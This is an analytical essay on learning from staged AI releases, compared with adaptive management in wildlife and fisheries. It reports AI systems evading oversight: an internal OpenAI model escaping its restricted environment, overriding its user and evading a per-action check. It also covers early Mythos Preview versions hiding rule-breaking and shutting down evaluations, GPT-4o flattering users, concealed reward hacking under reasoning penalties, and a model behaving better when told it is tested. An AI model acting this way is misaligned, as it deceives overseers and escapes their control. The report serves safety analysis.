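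The programme also depends on groups with competing interests in the same water. Johnson and Pine describe how, after decades of lawsuits and conflict in Congress, a stakeholder committee gave federal, state, tribal and private groups a formal say in planning. The committee improved representation, and independent scientific review built enough trust for the adaptive management proposals to advance. However, some participants also worked outside the process to restrict possible recovery measures. Better data would not have stopped them, because they could pursue their interests elsewhere if they disliked the emerging findings.

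### Experimental areas in the Northwest forests

The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 covers about 24 million acres of federal land in Washington, Oregon and northern California. It was meant to protect the northern spotted owl and other species of old forest while allowing some logging. The plan set aside ten adaptive management areas, totaling about 1.5 million acres, where foresters could test whether alternatives to its standard rules would protect wildlife as well or better.

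Foresters were officially free to experiment in these areas, but they carried out few such tests. George Stankey and colleagues, who assessed the areas in the early 2000s, found that agencies and regulators were reluctant to take risks, that many of the standard protections still applied there, and that funding had dwindled. Anyone who proposed a trial had to show beforehand that it would not harm protected species, which was often what the trial was meant to find out.

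Researchers did learn something important in the same forests from a field experiment on barred owls, which had moved in from eastern North America and were displacing spotted owls. Logging had also destroyed much of the spotted owls' habitat. The researchers removed barred owls from some areas and left them in others. Spotted owl populations declined by 0.2% a year with removal and by 12.1% a year without it, according to results published in 2021. In 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a strategy that permits much wider removal. The experiment had a clear rival explanation to habitat loss, a comparison group and an agency with a decision to make, and most projects in the adaptive management areas lacked at least one of these. The Forest Service proposed amendments to the wider plan in November 2024.

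### What differed between the cases

Federal duck hunting rules expired each season, so managers had to set new ones every year, whether or not they had learned anything. One agency had the legal authority to decide, and it received the duck count on schedule. In the experimental forests, no deadline forced anyone to start a trial or act on its results. AI companies resemble the duck agency in that each new model requires another decision about release, but they usually lack the agency's published predictions and its formula for turning a result into a recommendation.

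How much managers must give up to learn also matters. Duck managers learned from hunting seasons they would have held anyway, so they gave up little and could continue for three decades, but their evidence was weak. Managers at Glen Canyon corrected a basic mistake about sand by deliberately running an unusual flow for a week, but they lost electricity generation. Like the duck managers, an AI company that only watches ordinary use gives up little to learn but gets weak evidence.

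These comparisons are only suggestive, because ducks, sturgeon and forests differ in so many ways that four cases cannot show which difference mattered. The duck programme had no control group, so nobody knows how mallards or hunters would have fared without it. Many of its favourable assessments also come from people who built or ran it, including Johnson, although they published many of its faults too. To isolate the effect of learning, researchers need to assign different approaches at random across many similar places. This is rare in the field, but one study did it with angling clubs.

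## Developers' own reports of what release taught them

Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made five of the best-documented attempts to learn from an AI release. In each case, the developer gave some group of people access to a model, watched what happened and wrote an account of it. Most of what outsiders know about each case comes from the developer's account.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

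In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's final report on the project, explains that the gaps gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

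OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could not take any version back and could only decide whether to publish the next one. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, might change its plan to release the largest version.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it listed what it had learned. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small last increase made it "more inclined to release". A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy, after further training on them. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of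 the full model's text, but thought this too low to rely on alone. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of the texts on a website, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, only about one flag in six would be correct.

OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. With no failure to explain, the question is whether any finding could have changed the decision to release the full model. The credibility survey is the only result that OpenAI explicitly tied to that decision, and OpenAI chose a comparison that favoured release. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the version OpenAI had published three months earlier, but 0.84 points above the version before that. A developer that compares each model only with its last release can accept a large total increase in credibility through a series of small ones. The Middlebury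 result gave a reason for caution but did not stop the release. OpenAI's August statement had not specified how bad a finding would have to be to stop it.

Holding the model back had also become less useful. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that several outside researchers had reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. OpenAI noted that others had released larger models since August. It kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI lacked historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, so the company had to generate its own evidence. On that reading, OpenAI learned much more from GPT-2 about how to run a staged release than about how to make a model safe.

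### Brundage's objection

OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety instead attributed the caution over GPT-2 to the discontinuous view of AGI. Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the release and later led policy research at the company, objected publicly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, saying that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He wrote that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

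Brundage worried that if OpenAI's new history casts GPT-2 as a case of excessive caution, anyone concerned about the next model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without it, he expected the company to "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage is right about the sequence of events, since the 2019 announcements describe stages, partners and a plan that findings could change. Motives are harder to check, and he is defending a process he helped run. Still, the lack of observed serious misuse by November 2019 does not show that the caution was unnecessary, because the public had only the smaller versions until then.

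OpenAI also seems to have edited the passage. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes it as describing caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, while Nolan quotes "outsized caution", which is slightly less judgmental. Either way, the company and one of the people who handled the release drew nearly opposite lessons from the same nine months, so it is hard to say which lesson lasted.

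### GPT-3 and the misuse OpenAI had not expected

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. It again released in stages, starting with a private beta, but this time it kept the model on its own servers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Brundage wrote with seven colleagues, covers the first two years.

OpenAI's earlier research had concentrated on influence operations, in which someone spreads misleading political content on a large scale, and its first rules and detection systems reflected this. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common, and it admits that it was slow to act on some of them because it had no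 clear policy.

As a safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to suspect that short posts, which boost or draw attention to misleading content, might be the greater risk.

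This is fairly close to what Walters and Hilborn wanted from fisheries managers. OpenAI had a theory about the harm, tried a different rule and changed its mind. The evidence is thin, though, because OpenAI gives no figures and its work on long outputs involved a small number of customers, who may have behaved better than average. Spam messages are short anyway, so a length cap could hinder propagandists even if it did nothing about spam. OpenAI reported no test of the new hypothesis about short posts.

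The clearest lasting change was in evaluation. OpenAI found that academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some measured only one narrow kind of bias, some used multiple-choice questions, and many used prompts unlike those of real customers. OpenAI therefore built its own measures of toxic output, along with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for content such as harassment and self-harm. It used both to clean the training data for later models. This fix is more durable than the reminder about a child's age in the pharmacy example, because cleaner data goes into the next model from the start.

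These lessons also came from restricted access. OpenAI ended the waiting list only after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

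In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). He compared it to a good post-mortem of a system outage.

According to the longer account, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease,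 and later called this decision "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Flattery makes people approve of an answer, so a test that counts approval will tend to favour a flattering model however many people take part. The update made this worse because OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, then used the same kind of rating to help judge whether the training had worked. Wentworth's software executive had a similar problem with the error messages on his dashboard.

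OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but tentative. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new rating signal, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the old version, but this removed all the changes at once, so it didn't show which one was responsible. OpenAI could test this by training several versions, each leaving out one change, and measuring how sycophantic each version is.

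OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned an extra "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would comment before launch. These commitments are better than a general promise to be careful, but they fall short of a decision trigger because OpenAI did not specify in its account what result would stop a launch or who would have to act on it.

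OpenAI also came close to double-loop learning. It said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. This changes the company's goals as well as how it tests a model.

OpenAI was still testing for sycophancy when it launched its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. It reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%, on prompts designed to elicit them. But many users missed the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Later that year families and users sued the company in California, alleging that GPT-4o's agreeable and emotionally engaging manner had contributed to suicides and delusions. One of the deaths occurred two weeks before the April update, so withdrawing that update could not have removed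 whatever risk the earlier version carried. Sycophancy fell on OpenAI's own measure, but it is much less clear whether the change protected the people most at risk, because short test prompts may have little in common with months of conversation.

How much this case supports public deployment is also debatable. Public use made the model's sycophancy obvious within three days, while earlier checks had left only a vague unease. But OpenAI could have looked for sycophancy before release, and it already had researchers working on related issues.

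### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI described the internal model whose use it had paused. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its restricted computer environment.

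On one occasion the model found a better method for a public contest in training small language models. Its user had told it to report the result only inside the company, but the contest's instructions were to post work publicly, and the model followed those. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. On another occasion the model tried to obtain other entrants' private solutions and worked around a check that had blocked it. The check examined actions one at a time, and each looked harmless on its own.

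OpenAI paused access and worked on several causes of the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember made them behave well for longer. It used the incidents to create new evaluations and built a monitor that reviews the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user if the model seems about to exceed a limit. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

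Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay was an imperfect comparison because the model's behavior varies between runs and OpenAI could not reconstruct every situation exactly. Testing safeguards on the incidents that inspired them may also overstate how well they work on other kinds of failure.

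Even so, OpenAI completed more of the loop here than in any of its earlier cases. Staff noticed the failures, engineers found at least one cause and tested a fix, and the company stopped using the model until it had something better. The answer to the fourth question is provisional. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, though its agents broke out of a test environment that same month. It also kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often, so the safeguards in use after a year may differ from the ones it tested.

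### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, shows that staff had done much of the learning about that behaviour before this release.

Anthropic held a model back from widespread internal use for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so. A team ran about a dozen kinds of assessment, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own and recommended going ahead with internal use. Over several weeks of monitored use, Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. An early version published a user's internal code on a public page.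 When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation, it shut down everyone's evaluations of that kind. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it.

Anthropic concedes that its review missed the most concerning behaviour. It says the automated tests could not easily imitate very long working sessions, the small group of testers produced too little variety, and testers with only one day tended to look for blatant failures. It also says the behaviour was rare, with clear cover-ups appearing in fewer than one in a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A review of 10,000 such sessions would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one.

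Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version, but says some tendency towards reckless action remains. By the rule of three, it would take about three million clean sessions to be 95% confident that the new rate is below one in a million, so a fall from a rate that was already lower than that is very hard to demonstrate. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs and tests in more realistic conditions.

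In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic also reports that it found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the project. It considered them tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable models. It also gave less weight than before to the good record of earlier models, because the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than previous jumps. A year earlier, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had made a similar point to Nolan about OpenAI, saying that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time.

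Anthropic may not have retained some of those lessons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the company's report of August 2026, covers training that directly rewarded misaligned behaviour, grading pressure on the models' written reasoning, and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. At least some of these may be older mistakes discovered later, so they do not prove that Anthropic repeated its mistakes, but they do suggest that the errors found in April were not the only ones.

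Anthropic's small pilots with outside partners produced no reports of serious misbehaviour by the model and no concerns that staff had not already raised. The partners did find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the partner programme, reports that about 50 partners discovered more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, most of them in the first month. In a parallel search of open-source software, outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

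Repairs were much slower. By late May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a lower share, 97 of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities (6%). Some of the delay was normal, since maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

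Anthropic acted on what it learned from limited release. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new partners and a gradual shift of support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. But the lesson was mainly about how fast the software industry can adapt, which OpenAI counts as a separate benefit from learning to make the next model safer.

The same announcement said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed. One week later, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had moved from "no existing safeguards" to a public version in less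 than three months. The unrestricted line stayed closed to the public, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page still describes access to the successor model, Mythos 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

An outsider cannot tell from these statements which of the partners' findings, if any, convinced the company that the safeguards were ready. The improvements may well have been real, and the work could have finished that week.

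### Who needed to have access

GPT-2 produced no failure that OpenAI had to fix. In the other four cases, the main failures became known at different stages of access.

| Case | Who had access at the time | What the developer changed | Evidence that it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Approved customers | Evaluations, classifiers, training data | Used for later models |
| GPT-4o update | The public | Launch process, tests for sycophancy | Better test scores for GPT-5 |
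| Long-running model | Selected staff | Training, evaluations, monitoring of whole sessions | Several weeks with the same model |
| Mythos Preview | Staff | Training, review before internal use | No clear cover-ups by the final version |

Only the GPT-4o failure was discovered through full public release. The long-running model received the most thorough repair, after a small group inside the company had used it, so that case supports staged exposure much more than public exposure.

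Internal use has practical advantages for this purpose. A company can record whole sessions and ask users what they intended. It can withdraw the model without breaking a promise to customers. If something goes wrong, the engineers who can fix it may work near the people who saw it.

Internal use reveals a lot about how a model misbehaves but very little about how strangers misuse it, because staff don't represent the public. They rarely try to sell fake medicine or become emotionally dependent on a prototype. Discovering how people would misuse GPT-3 required outside users, although approved customers were enough. Detecting a chatbot's slow effects on vulnerable people may require a still larger and more varied group, and the argument for wide release is strongest for these effects. That argument is uncomfortable because the people who supply the information also suffer the harm.

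Internal use is also risky. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that internal use may help a company assess its model's alignment, but favors using the model first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. The early versions of Mythos Preview give some support to that view, since they had access to the company's own code and evaluations when they went wrong. Starting with a few trusted outside users, with nothing important connected to the model, might be safer than starting with either internal use or public release.

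These comparisons are rough. The companies kept the long-running model and Mythos Preview from the public partly because those models were more dangerous, and developers have more problems to notice in a more dangerous model and more reason to act on them.

### Why these accounts are weak evidence

The developers decided which cases to write about. Suppose a company finds 40 serious failures in a year, repairs 10 of them properly and publishes accounts of four, all from those 10. A reader sees four successes out of four, when the true rate is one in four. This can happen without anyone lying, because engineers are more likely to write about a failure they have fixed than one that still puzzles them. The field of adaptive management had the same problem, since abandoned experiments seldom reached a journal.

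None of the accounts shows what the company would have learned another way. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its approach had reduced harm compared with a "more hands-off" one, but few people propose that. The useful comparison is with more testing before release or longer access for a smaller group. A dedicated test might have caught GPT-4o's flattery, and replaying old conversations with a new model might have caught some of the other failures.

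OpenAI also concluded that its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But a limited release can seem to support that conclusion whether it goes well or badly. A good result makes the model look safe enough to release more widely, and after a bad one the developer can say that deployment revealed a problem that tests had missed. A company could make the claim testable by stating beforehand how many serious failures it expects each stage to reveal, and how few would persuade it that the stage was not worth the risk.

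Both companies also benefit commercially if people believe that release makes AI safer. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 statement felt like marketing. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The timing doesn't show that one caused the other, but a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to conclude that its safeguards are ready.

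Companies also choose when to publish. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's own policy probably required it to release its assessment when the first outside customers received the model, instead of waiting for the public announcement on 7 April. The argument depends on whether that early access counted as public deployment, which the policy left unclear.

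Partners are not fully independent either. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside testers may seem to risk losing early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets that access. Anthropic's partners had good reason to want to keep a tool that found hundreds of flaws in their software, so their silence about the model's misbehaviour is a little less reassuring.

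These accounts still deserve some credit. OpenAI admitted that it had overridden its own testers, and Anthropic admitted that its review had missed the worst behaviour. Neither admission flatters the company that made it, so both are probably true. The claim that usually follows, that the company has now dealt with the problem, is weaker. It would be easier to believe if developers published a complete list of the serious failures they found after each stage of access, including those they had not managed to fix.

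## Controlled tests of learning from use

A study needs a comparison to show what a release adds, and few studies of adaptive management or AI include one. The clearest example in resource management is an experiment with angling clubs in Lower Saxony, Germany.

### Anglers who helped run the experiment

German angling clubs manage the waters they fish, and many stock them with hatchery fish to improve the catch. *Efficacy of lecture-based environmental education for biodiversity conservation* (Fujitani, McFall and colleagues, 2016) puts the total at around 77 million fish in 2010. Stocking often fails and can harm wild fish through competition, disease or interbreeding. In *Insights into Fisheries Management Practices*, von Lindern and Mosler (2014) surveyed 349 Swiss anglers and concluded that they kept stocking partly because nobody checked whether it worked.

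Marie Fujitani and her colleagues did check. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Co-production of environmental knowledge by fisheries scientists and practitioners* (2017), the scientists followed marked carp and pike in 24 lakes over five years. They also measured what the anglers learned, in three groups:

- A placebo group heard a 90-minute lecture on general fish ecology.
- A second group heard a lecture of four and a half hours on stocking and its risks.
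- A third group heard the stocking lecture and then helped the scientists plan and evaluate the experiments.

The researchers randomly assigned six clubs to the placebo lecture and 11 to the stocking lecture. Five of the 11 then received a further treatment, apparently the joint experiments.

At first, the 115 anglers who heard the lecture gained 0.36 to 0.72 points more than the 86 in the placebo group on the questionnaire's rating scales for all six topics. Ten months later, they had clearly retained only one topic, that stocking does not always add fish. Their sense of a personal duty to stock fell by 0.22 points, but the plausible range was from a fall of about 0.5 to a slight rise, so the lecture may not have affected it.

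Fujitani, McFall and colleagues (2016) reported in *The dual role of collaborative active adaptive management* that, after eight months, anglers who took part in the experiments retained four times as many topics as the lecture group. They were also the only group that planned to rely less on stocking. *Research on an equal footing promotes sustainability*, from IGB, the Berlin institute that led the work, adds that their personal norms changed and that they became more willing to improve habitats or limit catches instead. In terms of organisational learning, the lecture produced mainly single-loop learning, while taking part also changed the assumptions behind the practice.

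The third group spent far more time with scientists than the others did, which may explain some of the difference. The study also measured knowledge and intentions, which could change without a club changing how it stocked fish. Walters commented that perhaps 10 of about 50 attempts at experimental management had changed policy, and that the few whose results managers took seriously all closely involved fishermen or other stakeholders. An AI developer could run a similar comparison among the managers who approve its releases. One group would read a monthly summary of failures, and the other would help design and judge a trial of a safeguard.

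### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests whether records of one model's use can predict how the next will behave. Williams and colleagues carried it out in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
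4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind, and use the resulting rate as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 turns.

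| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

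OpenAI already had a set of tests, called Challenging Prompts, built from users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Three of the six misses were for extremist content. Challenging Prompts never drew such content from any of the models, although its real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Testing a model on hard prompts can show how it handles them, but gives little idea of how often a failure will occur in ordinary use.

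Three of the 2026 study's researchers had described "production evaluations" in December 2025, and the study took its categories of misalignment from that work with slight changes. Anthropic did something similar when it replayed a week of staff coding requests before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview. OpenAI also built evaluations from its long-running model's failures and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in later use, though it published no comparison group.

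The simulation did less well against a forecast of no change, the benchmark that Koons and colleagues had applied to mallards. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). They point out that it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

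A launch committee would know only the old model's rates and the forecasts for the new one. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of those the real rate moved in the predicted direction. Eight cases are too few to establish a success rate, but a committee should be wary of relying on such a forecast alone.

OpenAI also made its final forecasts after the release. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulator after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before the team first looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors, and the published results are more credible because both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

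### What the replay missed

The largest error was for the browser trick. The forecast implied that the trick would almost disappear, but it became about three times as common, 21 times the forecast rate. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. They concluded that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulator and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, their worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

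Such differences matter even more for AI agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI could not safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, so it had another model imitate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A third model judged which session in each pair was real, and at first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. But they had tuned the simulator against the same kind of judge, so a different judge might still detect flaws.

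The replay does help with the problem that models can recognise tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. A model that behaves well in a replay is therefore less likely to be doing so because it has recognised a test.

These findings support part of the case for iterative deployment, because records of real use improved on OpenAI's earlier tests. But they weaken the case for releasing each new model to discover its common failures. OpenAI found in retrospect that the automated search would have caught the browser trick before GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, reached the public. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure.

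Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts from old public conversations, without access to a company's records. These conversations will become less useful as people use AI in new ways, so some release is still needed to keep the collection current.

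OpenAI says the method has already informed its safeguards and deployment decisions, but gives no example of a launch that the method changed. The study therefore provides good evidence about noticing problems, but much less about acting on them.

### Users as an unseen reward

Use can also change the next model without anyone at the company learning anything. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) use "iterative deployment" to mean a training process in which people publish the AI answers they like and developers collect those answers from the web to train the next model. They note that GPT-3.5's training data already included text that users had written with GPT-3.

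The researchers simulated the process with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, on three kinds of planning problem: rearranging stacks of blocks, sending robots around Mars, and pushing boxes through a maze. The model tried 1,000 problems of each kind. A program discarded the wrong answers and kept only the shortest plan when it had several correct ones for the same problem. The researchers then trained the model on the remaining answers and repeated the cycle.

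After five generations, the number of solved problems had risen by 196% for the blocks, 401% for the robots and 196% for the boxes. The problems stayed the same throughout, so the model may have remembered some solutions it first found by luck. But it also found longer plans. In the blocks problems, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

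Corrêa and colleagues then proved that this selection is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, adjusts a model in proportion to:

R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change that makes this answer more likely, and R(y) is the reward. If the reward is 1 for answers people keep and 0 for answers they discard, the discarded answers have no effect, and the kept ones change the model in the same direction as ordinary training on them would. For answers saved from earlier generations, the proof adds weights to account for the different model that produced them.

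Users' choices about which answers to publish therefore act as a reward that the company did not specify. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could conflict with safety training and that biases could build up over generations of models. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering and users are twice as likely to publish a flattering answer as a blunt one. If each new model copied the published mix exactly, the flattering share would rise over five generations to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. Real models also train on a lot of other text, so the change would be slower.

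The experiment did not test this warning. A program selected the correct plans, whereas people may publish an answer because it is funny or agrees with them. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which used people's ratings as a training signal, suggests that the concern is reasonable, although OpenAI chose that signal deliberately. Researchers could test the warning by repeating the experiment with human selectors and measuring whether the model's refusals of dangerous requests weaken from one generation to the next.

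### Training away the evidence

A developer that finds a failure in use may try to train it away, and an accident at Google shows how this can go wrong. Google had penalized a model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect of mistakenly applying this penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results, which come from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

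Over the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But it used words associated with hacking 61% less often, so someone who judged progress by reading its reasoning would have thought it had improved a lot.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end and mention about 80. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 11 to about 46.

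The penalty failed to correct the cause because successful shortcuts were still rewarded. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, but it would then lose the high scores they earned. It could keep those scores by taking shortcuts without writing about them. The developers would also have found the next shortcut harder to notice, because they had trained away some of the evidence they relied on.

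In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The quoted figures don't show that the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have become more common during training anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

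A visible failure can also become rarer without any new training. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer that tested the model only with such a line in the prompt would greatly underestimate how often it takes the shortcut.

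Researchers could better test a repair by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for mentioning shortcuts and one with a corrected scoring system that no longer rewards taking them. They would then count the shortcuts in each copy's solutions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find what to correct.

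### Harms outside the tests

None of these experiments provides much evidence about severe harms that are too rare to appear in a sample of conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sample. That would help with known dangers, but old conversations may not reveal a danger created by a new ability.

Attackers are also largely missing from the replay. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, developers who reach the model through their own software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to train on their data. People planning serious misuse have good reason to be in one of these groups. The simulation also generates only one reply at a time, so it does not show what happens when a determined attacker reads a refusal and tries again.

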